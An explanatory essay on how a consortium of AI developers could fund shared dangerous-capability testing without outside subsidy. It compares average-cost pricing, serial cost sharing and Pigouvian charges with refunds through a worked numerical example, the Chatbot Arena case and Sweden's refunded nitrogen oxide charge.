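# Funding shared AI safety testing without an outside subsidy: charges, refunds and budget balance

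## What developers share when they share safety testing

In AI safety testing, a developer or an outside body it hires checks whether an AI model could cause serious harm, for instance by helping a novice make a biological weapon or by attacking computer networks. Such testing is expensive, but much of the preparation is the same for every model, so competing developers can pay for it and use it together. A group that does this is a consortium, and each developer in it is a member. The operator runs the shared testing and collects and pays out money under the consortium's rules.

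Sharing safety testing creates two money problems. Members tend to overuse scarce resources, such as the hours of expert testers, and to underpay for resources that all of them can use, such as a good test method. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how rules can lead self-interested people to a good result for the group. It offers charges, refunds and contribution rules for both problems. Many of these leave the operator short of money, and others leave it with a surplus it cannot return without weakening the incentives. The difficulty is greatest for a consortium that takes no outside subsidy, meaning money from non-members such as governments or philanthropists.

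### What goes into a safety test

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how large developers test for dangerous capabilities. The Forum is an industry-backed non-profit with board members from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The work starts with threat modelling, in which developers and subject experts write down, step by step, how a harm could come about and where a model might help. The tests vary widely in cost.

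A relative capability assessment compares the new model with an older one that the developer already considers safe enough. It relies mostly on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks used to compare models, and takes days. A bottleneck assessment checks the model for a skill whose absence, experts think, holds back most would-be attackers, such as carrying out a laboratory protocol. It often adds red teaming, in which experts try to draw harmful help out of the model as an attacker would. This assessment takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if early findings raise questions. In a threat simulation, novices might attempt a harmless stand-in for the steps of an attack, some with the model and some without, and the testers compare their success rates. The Frontier Model Forum calls such studies "extremely resource intensive" and suggests that developers might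 best run them periodically to gauge risk across the field, rather than for each release.

The inputs are thus varied: virologists and security specialists, computing power, isolated environments in which a dangerous run can do no damage, versions of the model that refuse fewer requests, test questions, scoring rules and the threat models. Prices are hard to estimate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives estimates, "with very high uncertainty", for outside audits of a developer's safety and security practices, which cover more than a single test. The lightest level might cost $300,000 to $600,000 per engagement and the next level $1 million or more, while audits with continuous access could cost several million dollars a year.

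### Testing capacity and common test suites

Who should pay for an input depends mostly on whether one member's use leaves less for the others. In shared testing, this is true only of testing capacity, and expert hours are the clearest example. Few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure outside assessments, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), and re-running a developer's tests in full takes substantial time and computing power. Developers also bring in outsiders to add capacity during periods of intensive testing. If several rivals prepare launches in the same month, they will want the same experts at the same time.

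Secure facilities are another scarce resource that developers can share. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists secure infrastructure for third-party evaluation among the needs that recur across its research areas. A consortium can do less about shortages within the developers themselves. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) points out that outside testing requires technical, legal and physical safeguards, and that the staff who know how to set these up may have no time to spare.

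Unseen test items are a less obvious kind of capacity. A question does not vanish when a model answers it, but it loses value as a test once developers or their models know it. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, write an item's power to tell leading models apart as

φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

where θ is the difficulty of the item, c is the capability of the best current models, and z, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the item has become predictable through leaks, training data or deliberate optimisation. The function φ peaks where difficulty matches capability. An item of the right difficulty with z = 0.5 therefore has half the power of a fresh one. For the design of a consortium the two causes of wear need separate treatment. A rise in c comes from progress across the industry and would happen without any sharing. A rise in z can come from one member's use, and then every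 other member has a worse test.

Researchers disagree about how fast items wear out in this way. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) likens wide use of a benchmark to repeated use of a validation set, the data on which developers tune a model, because over time they select the techniques that happen to suit it. It advises holding some items back. But *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) cites work in which models' scores on two old and heavily used image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, closely tracked their scores on newly collected images, which suggests that reuse had done little harm. Language models are more exposed than those image classifiers, since developers train them on text from the open internet and sometimes on data from calls to a closed model, and both can contain test questions. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes at least five kinds of contamination and finds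 that a private test set deals with only one of them, although two outside coders who applied the scheme agreed only weakly, so its categories are not yet firm. It seems safest to assume that members use up unseen items, at a rate nobody has measured well.

All members can use a common test suite of methods, threat models and reusable test environments without using it up. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* describes two examples. The Virology Capabilities Test, by the biosecurity group SecureBio, has 322 questions with text and images on practical problems in virus research, and is available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers. A framework by the firm Nemesys Insights contains about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, and its release awaits a review of the hazards of publishing them. One developer's use of either set does not directly reduce its value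 to another, apart from the slow loss of freshness just described. A threat simulation is only partly shareable in this way, because it uses up expert time but produces results that everyone can read.

A consortium that has paid for a test suite will still have to pay to renew it, because benchmarks become saturated, meaning that the best models score too close together for the benchmark to separate them. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a study of sixty widely used benchmarks that found high or very high saturation in twenty-nine.

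A shared testing program cannot assume that its members want a published benchmark. In the interviews behind *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), people who build safety benchmarks in industry said their companies do not use published benchmarks in the evaluations on which they base decisions. The Frontier Model Forum, however, names several published benchmarks as common tools for comparing models on biological and other risks. Both accounts may be right if companies use published benchmarks for a first screening and private tests for important decisions. In that case, a suite's methods and environments are worth more to members than its public questions.

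### Why members overuse capacity and underpay for suites

An externality is a cost or benefit that one member's action creates for others but that is not included in that member's bill. If a developer books the only available virologist for two weeks, forcing a rival to delay its launch, the delay is an externality.

Using shared testing capacity creates harmful externalities. A member deciding whether to book another test compares the test's value with its own bill. It ignores the longer queue, higher fees for scarce experts and worn test items that the others will face, so it books tests whose full cost exceeds their value. *Incentive Mechanisms to Prevent Efficiency Loss of Non-Profit Utilities* (Barreto, Mojica-Nava and Quijano, 2019) studies the same pattern in electricity cooperatives that charge customers just enough to cover costs. It defines a tragedy of the commons as a situation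 in which every user has a reason to take more even at the best outcome for the group.

The externality from common test suites is a benefit. Suppose, with invented figures, that a suite costs 10 and would save each of three members 6. The three would save 18 in total, but a member that paid for the suite alone would lose 4, so each prefers to wait for another to pay. If nobody pays, the result is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no member gains by changing its own choice alone. A member that switched to paying would go from 0 to −4.

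Esposito and Zhang state the general version. A producer that captures only a fraction α of the value of a valid benchmark invests until α times the marginal value equals the marginal cost. Since α is below 1, it invests less than would be best for everyone. This is a standard result that follows from the assumptions. The size of the shortfall depends on α, which they do not estimate, and their evidence that the necessary experts are scarce comes from a single expert-labour platform, micro1. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes a similar diagnosis of AI safety research as a whole, citing its high initial costs and its large benefits to firms that did not pay.

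### What "no outside subsidy" rules out

A consortium has budget balance when its members' total payments equal the cost of the testing. If a round of tests costs 36, the budget balances when the members pay 36. If they pay 40, the operator has a surplus of 4, and if they pay 30, it has a deficit of 6. Barreto and colleagues define balance the same way, and describe a balanced scheme as one that neither needs outside money nor taxes its users.

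Without an outside subsidy, a scheme cannot run a deficit that somebody else covers. Members may cover a deficit themselves, but the extra levy then becomes part of what testing costs them, and they will take it into account when they decide how much to book. A surplus needs no outside money, but if a member's refund depends on what that member did, the refund works as a discount and can undo the charge that funded it.

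A consortium may have to do without an outside subsidy because nobody offers one or because the money runs out. The AI Safety Fund, which paid for the two biological test sets above, drew on four developers and several philanthropic donors. Its first manager, the Meridian Institute, announced in 2025 that it would wind down. The Frontier Model Forum took over the fund and plans to spend what remains on narrow projects, but each new model brings a new need for testing. A consortium may also prefer to be independent of a funder's terms and timetable, especially when a test has to be done within days or weeks. There is also a fairness argument that developers should pay for the checks because they create the risk and earn the revenue.

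There are serious arguments for an outside subsidy. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, describe evaluation as "a shared measurement infrastructure" that customers, investors and regulators rely on as well as developers. If many outsiders benefit, members who pay only for their own benefit will buy too little testing, even when they cooperate perfectly. Dave and colleagues also note that evaluators may face a conflict of interest when they are paid by the companies they evaluate, a problem that a consortium without outside money necessarily has. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* treats public grants as essential for failures of this kind, but offers a partial substitute. If the law required AI firms to carry insurance, and they did so through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, they would in effect have to join a common venture in safety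 research.

Without such a law, members can refuse to join. Voluntary participation means that no member is worse off inside the scheme than under a stated alternative, so the choice of alternative matters a lot. A developer that values a test at 12.5 and pays 12 for it is better off than with no test, but worse off than if it had paid an outside firm 10 for the same test. Barreto and colleagues use the weakest alternative, a net benefit of zero, which suits a household with one electricity supplier better than an AI company with its own testing team.

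### A running example

All figures in this example are invented. Three developers share testing capacity and run q₁, q₂ and q₃ tests, for a total of Q. The whole programme costs Q² units of money. One test costs 1, two cost 4 and six cost 36, because with each further test the operator has to find experts who are harder to get and replace more test items. A developer cannot avoid this rising cost by leaving the consortium, because it would still draw on the same pool of experts and items.

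Developer i values qᵢ tests at aᵢqᵢ − ½qᵢ², with a₁ = 13, a₂ = 14 and a₃ = 15. The negative term reflects diminishing returns, since the first tests settle the most pressing doubts about a model. The example leaves out common test suites and any benefit to rivals or the public. It allows fractions of a test and assumes, for now, that everyone knows everyone's numbers.

The best plan for the group makes total value minus total cost as large as possible. A small increase in developer i's testing adds value at the rate aᵢ − qᵢ, the slope of its value function, and adds cost at the rate 2Q, the slope of Q². If the added value were higher than the added cost, the group would gain from more tests by that developer, and if it were lower, from fewer. At the best plan the two are equal for each developer:

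aᵢ − qᵢ = 2Q

Barreto and colleagues derive this condition for their cooperative, and the cost in their worked example also contains the square of total demand. Adding the three equations gives 42 − Q = 6Q, so Q = 6 and each developer runs aᵢ − 12 tests.

| | Developer 1 | Developer 2 | Developer 3 | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aᵢ | 13 | 14 | 15 | |
| Tests | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Value | 12.5 | 26 | 40.5 | 79 |
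| Cost | | | | 36 |
| Net benefit | | | | 43 |

Adding or removing one whole test for Developer 3 would leave the group 1.5 worse off, which confirms the plan. A fourth test would be worth 11.5 to Developer 3 but would raise the total cost from 36 to 49. Giving up its third test would save the group 11, but Developer 3 would lose 12.5 in value.

Under this plan, payments of 6, 12 and 18 would balance the budget and leave the developers with net benefits of 6.5, 14 and 22.5, so all three would be better off than with no tests. The operator would arrive at these payments through average-cost pricing, which bills every test at total cost divided by the number of tests. However, developers choosing for themselves under that rule would not keep to the plan, because they would book more than six tests.

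## How average-cost pricing leads to too many tests

### Why an operator charges the average

Average-cost pricing is the obvious choice for an operator that must cover its costs without making a profit. The electricity utilities that Barreto and colleagues study use it, and include fuel, labour, maintenance and the cost of capital in their total cost. In the running example, Q tests cost Q² in total, so the price is Q per test and developer i pays qᵢQ for qᵢ tests. The price per test is 6 when members run six tests in total and 7 when they run seven.

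Average-cost pricing is easy to run because the operator needs only its own accounts and a count of bookings, and does not need to know what a test is worth to anyone. It is also hard to game. Chen, Razzolini and Turocy (2007), in *Congestion allocation for distributed networks*, note that it is the only cost-sharing method under which users cannot gain by merging their orders or splitting one order into several.

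Average-cost pricing can arise even where no money changes hands. Mosk-Aoyama and Roughgarden, in *Worst-Case Efficiency Analysis of Queueing Disciplines*, treat the total delay in a computer network as a cost that the users share. If the network serves data in order of arrival, each user bears delay in proportion to the traffic it sends, which is the average-cost rule with time in place of money. A consortium that let members book experts free of charge and wait their turn would divide the waiting among them in much the same way.

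### What a member leaves out

Under this rule, developer i's net benefit is aᵢqᵢ − ½qᵢ² − qᵢQ. A small increase in its testing raises its own bill at the rate Q + qᵢ, where Q is the price of the extra test and qᵢ is the increase in what it pays for the tests it already runs. But the group's total cost rises at the rate 2Q. The other members pay the difference, Q − qᵢ, because the price of their tests rises too.

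Suppose the three developers start from the best plan of 1, 2 and 3 tests, and Developer 1 considers a second test worth 11.5 to it. The price per test would rise from 6 to 7 and Developer 1's bill from 6 to 14, so it would gain 3.5. Developer 2's bill would rise by 2 and Developer 3's by 3 for tests they were running anyway, so the group as a whole would lose 1.5.

Each developer stops booking when the value of a little more testing equals the addition to its own bill:

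aᵢ − qᵢ = Q + qᵢ

Adding the three equations gives 42 − Q = 4Q, so Q = 8.4, and in the Nash equilibrium the developers run 2.3, 2.8 and 3.3 tests. The value of the testing rises from 79 to about 106.6, but its cost nearly doubles, from 36 to about 70.6, so the joint net benefit falls from 43 to about 36.0. The budget still balances exactly, so a consortium could not detect the problem from its accounts.

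The lightest user has the most to gain from overuse, because it bears the smallest part of the price rise. Developer 1, the lightest user here, more than doubles its testing, while Developer 3 adds only a tenth. Compared with the best plan under the same pricing rule, the other two developers lose, but Developer 1's net benefit rises from 6.5 to 7.9. A small member might well vote against a limit on bookings for this reason.

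It would not help if each developer ignored its own effect on the price. The three would then run 10.5 tests and have a joint net benefit of only 19.4. Barreto and colleagues prove that average-cost pricing is optimal for users who behave this way, and they blame the loss on technology that lets users anticipate prices. Their proof does not contradict these figures, because it compares only single prices that cover the utility's costs and counts only the users' benefit. A higher price would restrain demand, but the proof leaves out the surplus that the utility would keep.

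### How the loss grows with membership

Barreto and colleagues prove that when returns are diminishing or constant and average cost is rising, no user consumes less in equilibrium than at the group's optimum. If all users are identical and the price rises linearly with total demand, demand approaches twice the optimum as the number of users grows. If each user also values every unit equally, the share of the possible net benefit that the group keeps approaches zero. This is because each user's own part of the price rise is negligible in a very large group, so users keep consuming until the price equals the value of a unit, which leaves no net benefit.

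A consortium of AI developers has a handful of members, so the finite case matters more than the limit. Let N identical developers each value every test at a constant a, with total cost Q² as before. The best total satisfies a = 2Q, so it is a/2, and the joint net benefit is a²/4. Under average-cost pricing each developer sets a = Q + q, with q = Q/N. Then:

Q = aN/(N + 1)

joint net benefit = aQ − Q² = a²N/(N + 1)²

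The developers run 2N/(N + 1) times the optimal number of tests and get a fraction 4N/(N + 1)² of the maximum net benefit.

Constant values are an extreme assumption. With the running example's diminishing returns, the same steps give a retained share of 3(2N + 1)/(N + 2)² for identical developers. In *The Worst-Case Efficiency of Cost Sharing Methods in Resource Allocation Games*, Harks and Miller (2011) prove that 4N/(N + 1)² is the lowest possible retained share for identical users whenever the price rises linearly or faster. For unequal users, the share can be lower, but not below 4/(N + 3).

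| Members | Tests relative to the best plan (constant value) | Benefit kept (constant value) | Benefit kept (diminishing returns) | Lowest possible, unequal members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.50 | 75% | 84% | 67% |
| 4 | 1.60 | 64% | 75% | 57% |
| 5 | 1.67 | 56% | 67% | 50% |
| 6 | 1.71 | 49% | 61% | 44% |

For three developers the loss is noticeable but probably bearable. For six it is between two-fifths and a half, even if they are all alike. Adding developers can also reduce the total they keep. With a = 14 and the running example's diminishing returns, three developers would jointly keep 35.3 under average-cost pricing and six would keep 27.6, even though the total under the group's best plan would rise from 42 to 45.2. Refusing new members would not prevent this if the developers left outside hired the same experts.

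These figures all depend on average cost rising with use. If most of the cost were fixed, an extra test would lower the price for everyone, and members would book too few tests.

### Serial cost sharing

A consortium can reduce the overuse and still balance its budget by dividing the bill differently. Under the formula that Moulin and Shenker (1992) proposed in *Serial Cost Sharing*, the member that runs the fewest tests pays an equal share of what the total would cost if every member ran that few. The other members each pay the same amount, and also split equally the extra cost of raising all of them to the number run by the second-lowest user. The second-lowest user then owes nothing more, and the calculation continues with the remaining members until the heaviest user pays for the last increase alone.

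Applied to the best plan of 1, 2 and 3 tests, the formula works as follows:

- If all three ran one test, the cost would be 3² = 9, so Developer 1 pays 3.
- If Developers 2 and 3 each ran two tests and Developer 1 still ran one, the cost would be 5² = 25. Developers 2 and 3 split the increase of 16, so Developer 2 pays 3 + 8 = 11.
- The actual cost is 36. Developer 3 pays 11 plus the remaining 11, or 22.

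The payments add up to 36, which is the total cost of the tests, and they would equal the total cost for any other bookings too. Average-cost pricing would have charged 6, 12 and 18 for the same tests.

Developers who choose for themselves don't stay at the best plan under this rule either, but they come close. Developer 1's bill is 3q₁², however many tests the heavier users book, so it sets 13 − q₁ = 6q₁ and runs 1.86 tests. Developer 2's bill depends on its own bookings and Developer 1's, so it sets 14 − q₂ = 2(q₁ + 2q₂) and runs 2.06. Developer 3 pays the full cost of any further test it books, so it sets 15 − q₃ = 2Q and runs 2.39.

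| | Best plan, average-cost payments | Average-cost equilibrium | Serial equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer 1: tests (net benefit) | 1 (6.5) | 2.3 (7.94) | 1.86 (12.07) |
| Developer 2: tests (net benefit) | 2 (14) | 2.8 (11.76) | 2.06 (14.03) |
| Developer 3: tests (net benefit) | 3 (22.5) | 3.3 (16.34) | 2.39 (16.25) |
| Total tests | 6 | 8.4 | 6.3 |
| Total cost | 36 | 70.56 | 39.75 |
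| Joint net benefit | 43 | 36.03 | 42.35 |

The group keeps 98% of the possible benefit. Most of the remaining loss comes from how testing is divided, because the two lighter users still run more tests than in the best plan and the heaviest user runs fewer. Developer 3 is a little under 0.1 worse off than under average-cost pricing and could block the change if the consortium's rules required unanimity. A fixed payment of 0.1 from Developer 1 to Developer 3, agreed in advance and unrelated to bookings, would leave all three better off than under average-cost pricing. To agree on it, though, they would need to know roughly what each gains.

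Under serial cost sharing, unlike average-cost pricing, a heavy user can lower its bill by posing as two light ones. If Developer 3 booked its 2.39 tests in equal halves through two subsidiaries, the formula would treat them as the two lightest of four members, and their combined bill would be 11.43 instead of 16.75. The other two developers would pay the difference. Members of a consortium are known companies, so the operator could count affiliates as one member, but it would find this harder to do for an independent start-up that books tests on a larger partner's behalf.

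The serial rule is not always more efficient than average-cost pricing. It suits the running example because the three developers are alike. Suppose instead that each test is worth a constant 6 to one developer, 9 to another and 15 to the third. The best plan gives all 7.5 tests to the third, for a net benefit of 56.25. Average-cost pricing drives out the first developer and leaves the second with a single test, for a net benefit of 50. Under serial cost sharing, the heavy user's demand does not raise the two light users' charges, so they go on testing and the net benefit is only 36.75. Mosk-Aoyama and Roughgarden calculate the smallest share of the possible benefit that each rule can achieve, whatever the users' values, when the cost is quadratic, as it is here. With three users, that share is about 67% under average-cost pricing and 65% under the serial rule. With four or more, the serial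 rule has the better guarantee, and its lead grows with the number of users. It guarantees 56% with five users and 47% with ten, compared with 50% and 31% under average-cost pricing. A consortium of three very unequal developers would therefore have little reason to adopt the serial rule for efficiency, although it might still prefer a rule that does not price its smallest member out of safety testing.

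The better argument for the serial rule in a small group may be that its results are easier to predict. Moulin and Shenker show that when users have ordinary preferences with diminishing returns, the rule always leads to a single equilibrium, and no coalition can gain by departing from it. They also show that no other smooth cost-sharing rule has a unique equilibrium for all such preferences. Members can find the equilibrium by ruling out bad choices one after another. In the running example, Developer 1 doesn't need to guess anything about its rivals, and Developer 2 only needs to work out what Developer 1 will do.

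Two laboratory experiments tested whether people reach the predicted equilibrium. Chen (2003), in *An experimental study of serial and average cost pricing mechanisms*, paired participants who shared a quadratic cost. When participants knew all the payoffs, they played the equilibrium about equally often under both rules. When they saw only their own choices and earnings, they played it more often under the serial rule, and efficiency was also higher. Chen and colleagues later ran a harder version with 240 students in groups of four, each of whom valued the good differently. The predicted total demand was 30 under the serial rule and 44 under average-cost pricing. The serial rule did better than average-cost pricing under both information conditions, and play settled down faster.

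These results are encouraging, but they come from students who played for about $19 each, using values the experimenters assigned. A developer has to estimate what a test is worth to it and has far more at stake. The serial rule has been used in practice, though. Chen cites a study of Montana ranchers who divided the costs of irrigation ditches by variants of both rules. Some internet routers offer a scheduling method that applies the serial rule to delay. An operator could copy this method by giving every member's first test priority over anyone's second, which would protect light users from a rival's burst of bookings without changing the bills.

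### Evidence of overuse in AI testing

The best-documented case in AI is Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots. Visitors type a question, compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Developers value a high position and pay nothing for the votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tracked the models that appeared on the site under private names between January and March 2025. They found 27 variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release (43 including the site's separate ranking for vision models), 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories.

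A developer gains in two ways from entering many variants. First, it can publish only the best score, which is partly luck. When Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, the copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The size of this advantage is uncertain, because they describe their simulation inconsistently, reporting a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Second, the developer collects more of the visitors' questions, which it can use for training. In a training experiment, raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% lifted a model's win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks.

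Both gains disadvantage other developers. Visitors have limited time, so votes on private variants leave fewer for other models. Singh and colleagues entered only two copies to avoid diverting more votes. The training result is also an example of test items becoming less informative with use, because a developer that has trained on the Arena's questions can rise in the ranking without a comparable improvement elsewhere. To limit the problem, Singh and colleagues recommend capping the number of private variants each developer can test at once, for instance at three, and publishing every score.

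The case is better evidence for the general mechanism than for any forecast about a safety-testing consortium. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking. The site charged nothing, so the case cannot show how developers respond to an average-cost price. It also allowed only some developers to test privately, so part of the heavy use may reflect favourable treatment. The number of variants does not establish overuse in the economic sense, which depends on what the tests were worth to Meta and what they cost everyone else.

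Developers also have different motives for the two kinds of test. A high place on the Arena is good publicity, whereas the result of a dangerous-capability test can delay a launch. A developer that fears the result may book too few safety tests whatever the price. Overuse seems most likely for tests that developers also use to improve their models, and in the weeks before a launch, when a quick result is very valuable.

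There is less evidence of overuse for the two kinds of testing capacity that a consortium would mainly share, which are unseen test items and expert evaluators. How quickly unseen items wear out with use is still poorly measured. Expert evaluators are scarce, but a long queue for them would not show overuse, because it could equally mean that the industry had trained too few. A consortium could learn more by using its own booking records to compare how much its members test before and after a price change.

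## Charging per test: refunds, capacity and fixed costs

### A charge for the cost to others

The most direct remedy for overuse is a Pigouvian charge, which adds to each developer's bill the cost it ignores when it runs a test. Under average-cost pricing, this cost for developer i is Q − qᵢ per test, the number of tests the other members run. The charge is named after the economist Arthur Pigou, whose 1920 work also underlies modern road tolls. As *Simple vs. Optimal Congestion Pricing* (2026) explains, the road version charges each traveller the marginal cost of the trip to everyone else on the network.

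At the best plan of 1, 2 and 3 tests, the charges per test are 5 for Developer 1, 4 for Developer 2 and 3 for Developer 3. With charge cᵢ, each developer books until

aᵢ − qᵢ = Q + qᵢ + cᵢ

Adding the three equations gives 42 − Q = 4Q + 12, so Q = 6 and the developers run exactly 1, 2 and 3 tests. The lightest user pays the highest charge per test because it leaves out the most.

The charges bring in 5 + 8 + 9 = 22. The developers also pay 36 through the average-cost price, which covers the full cost, so the operator has a surplus of 22. If the operator kept it, the developers' net benefits would be 1.5, 6 and 13.5, and all three would be better off under average-cost pricing alone, despite the overuse. They would agree to the charges only if they got most of the money back.

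### Returning the surplus

A refund in proportion to each member's own tests cancels the charge. If the operator collects an extra 4 per test and returns the revenue at 4 per test, no member's bill changes, and the members go back to running 8.4 tests.

An equal refund weakens the charge but does not cancel it. With N members, each member gets back 1/N of any charge it pays, so the charge deters bookings only as much as an unrefunded charge 1 − 1/N times as large. Among three members, a charge of 4 has the same effect as an unrefunded charge of 2⅔, and they run 6.8 tests. To correct for this, the operator has to multiply the charge by N/(N − 1), which is 1.5 for three members and 1.2 for six.

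Suppose the operator wants one flat charge for everybody. The average of 5, 4 and 3 is 4, so it sets the charge at 4 × 1.5 = 6 and divides the revenue equally. Each developer then books until

aᵢ − qᵢ = Q + qᵢ + 6 − 2

where the 2 is the third of the charge that returns to it. The total is again six tests, now divided as 1.5, 2 and 2.5. Members pay 36 through the average-cost price and another 36 in charges, and each gets 12 back. Their net payments of 6, 12 and 18 add up to the cost of 36, so the budget balances exactly.

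The joint net benefit is 42.75. The shortfall of 0.25 arises because a flat charge is a little too low for Developer 1 and too high for Developer 3. Every member is better off than under average-cost pricing, although Developer 3 gains only 0.04. Members may find the scheme easier to accept if the operator describes it as paying 6 for every test above the group's average and receiving 6 for every test below it.

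If the operator knows enough to set the right charge, it can recover the last 0.25. It sells every test at a fixed price of 12 instead of at average cost, and splits the surplus equally among the members. Developer i then books until aᵢ − qᵢ = 12, which gives the best plan. Selling six tests raises 72, testing costs 36, and each member gets 12 back. The equal refund does not weaken the incentive, because at the best plan an extra test brings in 12 and costs the operator 12, leaving the surplus and the refund unchanged.

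| | Average-cost pricing | Flat charge of 6, equal refunds | Fixed price of 12, equal refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer 1: tests (net benefit) | 2.3 (7.94) | 1.5 (12.38) | 1 (12.5) |
| Developer 2: tests (net benefit) | 2.8 (11.76) | 2 (14) | 2 (14) |
| Developer 3: tests (net benefit) | 3.3 (16.34) | 2.5 (16.38) | 3 (16.5) |
| Total tests | 8.4 | 6 | 6 |
| Joint net benefit | 36.03 | 42.75 | 43 |

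The operator has to announce the price of 12 in advance and keep it fixed. If it recalculated the price as twice the number of tests booked, members would book fewer tests to keep the price down. With no refund, they would run only about 4.7 tests.

Equal refunds have a weakness too, because a member receives one even if it runs no tests. Under the fixed price of 12, a fourth developer with nothing to test could join and collect 9. A large developer could also enrol a subsidiary to collect a second refund. A consortium that pays equal refunds therefore needs strict rules about who can join.

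### How the operator finds the right charge

The operator can set the flat charge at 6 or the price at 12 only if it knows that the best total is six tests, which depends on a₁, a₂ and a₃. The developers know what testing is worth to them but have reasons not to reveal it. After everyone adjusts their bookings, Developer 1 would do best with a flat charge of about 9, because it runs few tests and gains from the refunds, while Developer 3 would do best with about 3. If the operator asked each member how much it valued testing and set the charge from the answers, Developer 1 would exaggerate and Developer 3 would understate. Some schemes avoid asking by calculating each member's payment from the bookings alone, as Barreto and colleagues do for their electricity cooperative, but these schemes have trouble balancing the budget.

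A majority vote would work in this case. Developer 2 would do best with a charge of 6, and one of the other two wants a higher charge while the other wants a lower one, so 6 would beat any other proposal. The vote works only because the middle user is also the average user. In a consortium with one very large member and several small ones, the small members could vote for a charge that was too high and fund themselves partly from the refunds.

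The operator could also find the right charge by trial and error. With a flat charge and equal refunds, the right charge happens to equal the best total number of tests, so the operator could set each round's charge to the number of tests booked in the previous round. Starting from 8.4, the total goes to 5.0, 6.4, 5.8 and 6.1, and settles at six. The method assumes that members respond only to the current charge, but a member that understood the rule might change its bookings to influence the next one. Conditions would also have to stay the same for several rounds, which seems unlikely when developers release new models every few months.

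Setting the flat charge somewhat wrong does little harm. With a charge of 3 or 9 instead of 6, the joint net benefit is still about 41.1, and any charge between 0 and 12 is better for the group than average-cost pricing. The same error in the fixed price does more harm. If the operator sets it 3 too high or too low, the joint net benefit drops to 38.3, because there is no longer an average-cost price that rises when members book more. An operator with a poor idea of its members' values should probably choose the flat charge and accept the small loss.

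Experience with road tolls supports using approximate charges. *Simple vs. Optimal Congestion Pricing* describes exact Pigouvian tolls as often impractical, partly because they would have to vary over time. London, Stockholm and New York still introduced congestion pricing, and New York's programme, which began in January 2025, has substantially reduced the number of vehicles.

### Sweden's charge on nitrogen oxides

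Sweden has run a large scheme of this type, with a high charge and almost complete refunds, since 1992. It charges power stations and other combustion plants for emitting nitrogen oxides, which acidify lakes and harm people's lungs. *Innovation Effects of the Swedish NOx Charge* (Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner, 2009) reports that each plant originally paid 40 Swedish kronor (SEK) per kilogram emitted, and that the regulator kept less than 1% for administration and returned the rest to the plants in proportion to the useful energy each produced. A plant with average emissions per unit of energy therefore got back about what it paid, while cleaner plants made money and dirtier ones lost it.

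The refund does not cancel the charge, because the charge depends on emissions and the refund on energy. It does weaken it slightly. A plant that emits another kilogram pays SEK 40 into the common pot and gets back its own share of that SEK 40. Its effective charge is

t × (1 − s)

where t is the official charge and s is the plant's share of all the energy produced. This is the formula for equal refunds with s in place of 1/N. No single owner has ever produced more than 12% of the total, so the effective charge has been at least SEK 35. In a consortium of three similar developers, the same kind of refund would remove a third of the charge.

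Emissions per unit of energy fell by 40% in the first three years and by 50% between 1992 and 2007. The charge can't explain the whole reduction, since the plants also had individual emission limits, which Sweden began introducing in 1988. About a third of the reduction between 1992 and 1996 cost the plants little or nothing. The scheme required continuous monitoring, and once operators could see their emissions, they found cheap adjustments to the combustion process. A consortium might see a similar effect just from showing members what each of their bookings costs the others.

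A comparison with emissions outside the scheme suggests that the charge had an effect. Naturvårdsverket's *Kväveoxidavgiften* (2025), the annual report of Sweden's environmental protection agency, says that nitrogen oxide emissions from industrial combustion have halved since 1990, while those from industrial processes, which the charge does not cover, have fallen by about 18%. The comparison is imperfect, because process emissions may be harder to reduce and some industrial combustion plants are outside the scheme.

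Plants responded unevenly to the charge. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner report a comparison of actual emissions in 1996 with a predicted level, the point at which further reductions would have cost a plant more than the charge. Energy plants emitted 289 kilograms per gigawatt hour, slightly below the predicted 300, while chemical and food plants emitted 235, well above the predicted 100. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner suggest that managers in the chemical and food industries had more pressing concerns because energy was a sideline for them. Developers might likewise ignore a testing charge if it were small compared with the value of an earlier launch.

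Because the refund depends on output, it also acts as a subsidy for producing energy by combustion, and plants produce more than they would if they paid for all the damage they cause. In a survey of 114 plants, this distortion accounted for about 3% of the scheme's total cost, compared with 20% for monitoring and 50% for emission reductions. Similarly, if a testing consortium based refunds on the number of models released, members would have a reason to release more models. Giving every member an equal refund avoids this, but it pays members that do nothing.

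Sweden accepted the distortion for practical reasons. Monitoring was too expensive for small plants, so the scheme excluded them, and without refunds the large plants would have been at a disadvantage. Refunds also reduced political resistance, which made a high charge possible. As monitoring became cheaper, the government lowered the threshold in two steps, from 50 to 25 gigawatt hours of useful energy a year. It raised the charge to SEK 50 in 2008.

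Progress has since stalled. According to Naturvårdsverket, emissions per unit of energy in 2024 were about 57% below their starting level but no lower than in 2014. Charges that year totalled SEK 573 million, and the refund was SEK 8.61 per megawatt hour. Of 415 production units, 113 received more than they paid. In *Förslag till förändrad NOx-avgift*, the agency proposes cutting the refund from 100% to 60%. It argues that the full refund weakens the incentive to reduce emissions and subsidises combustion.

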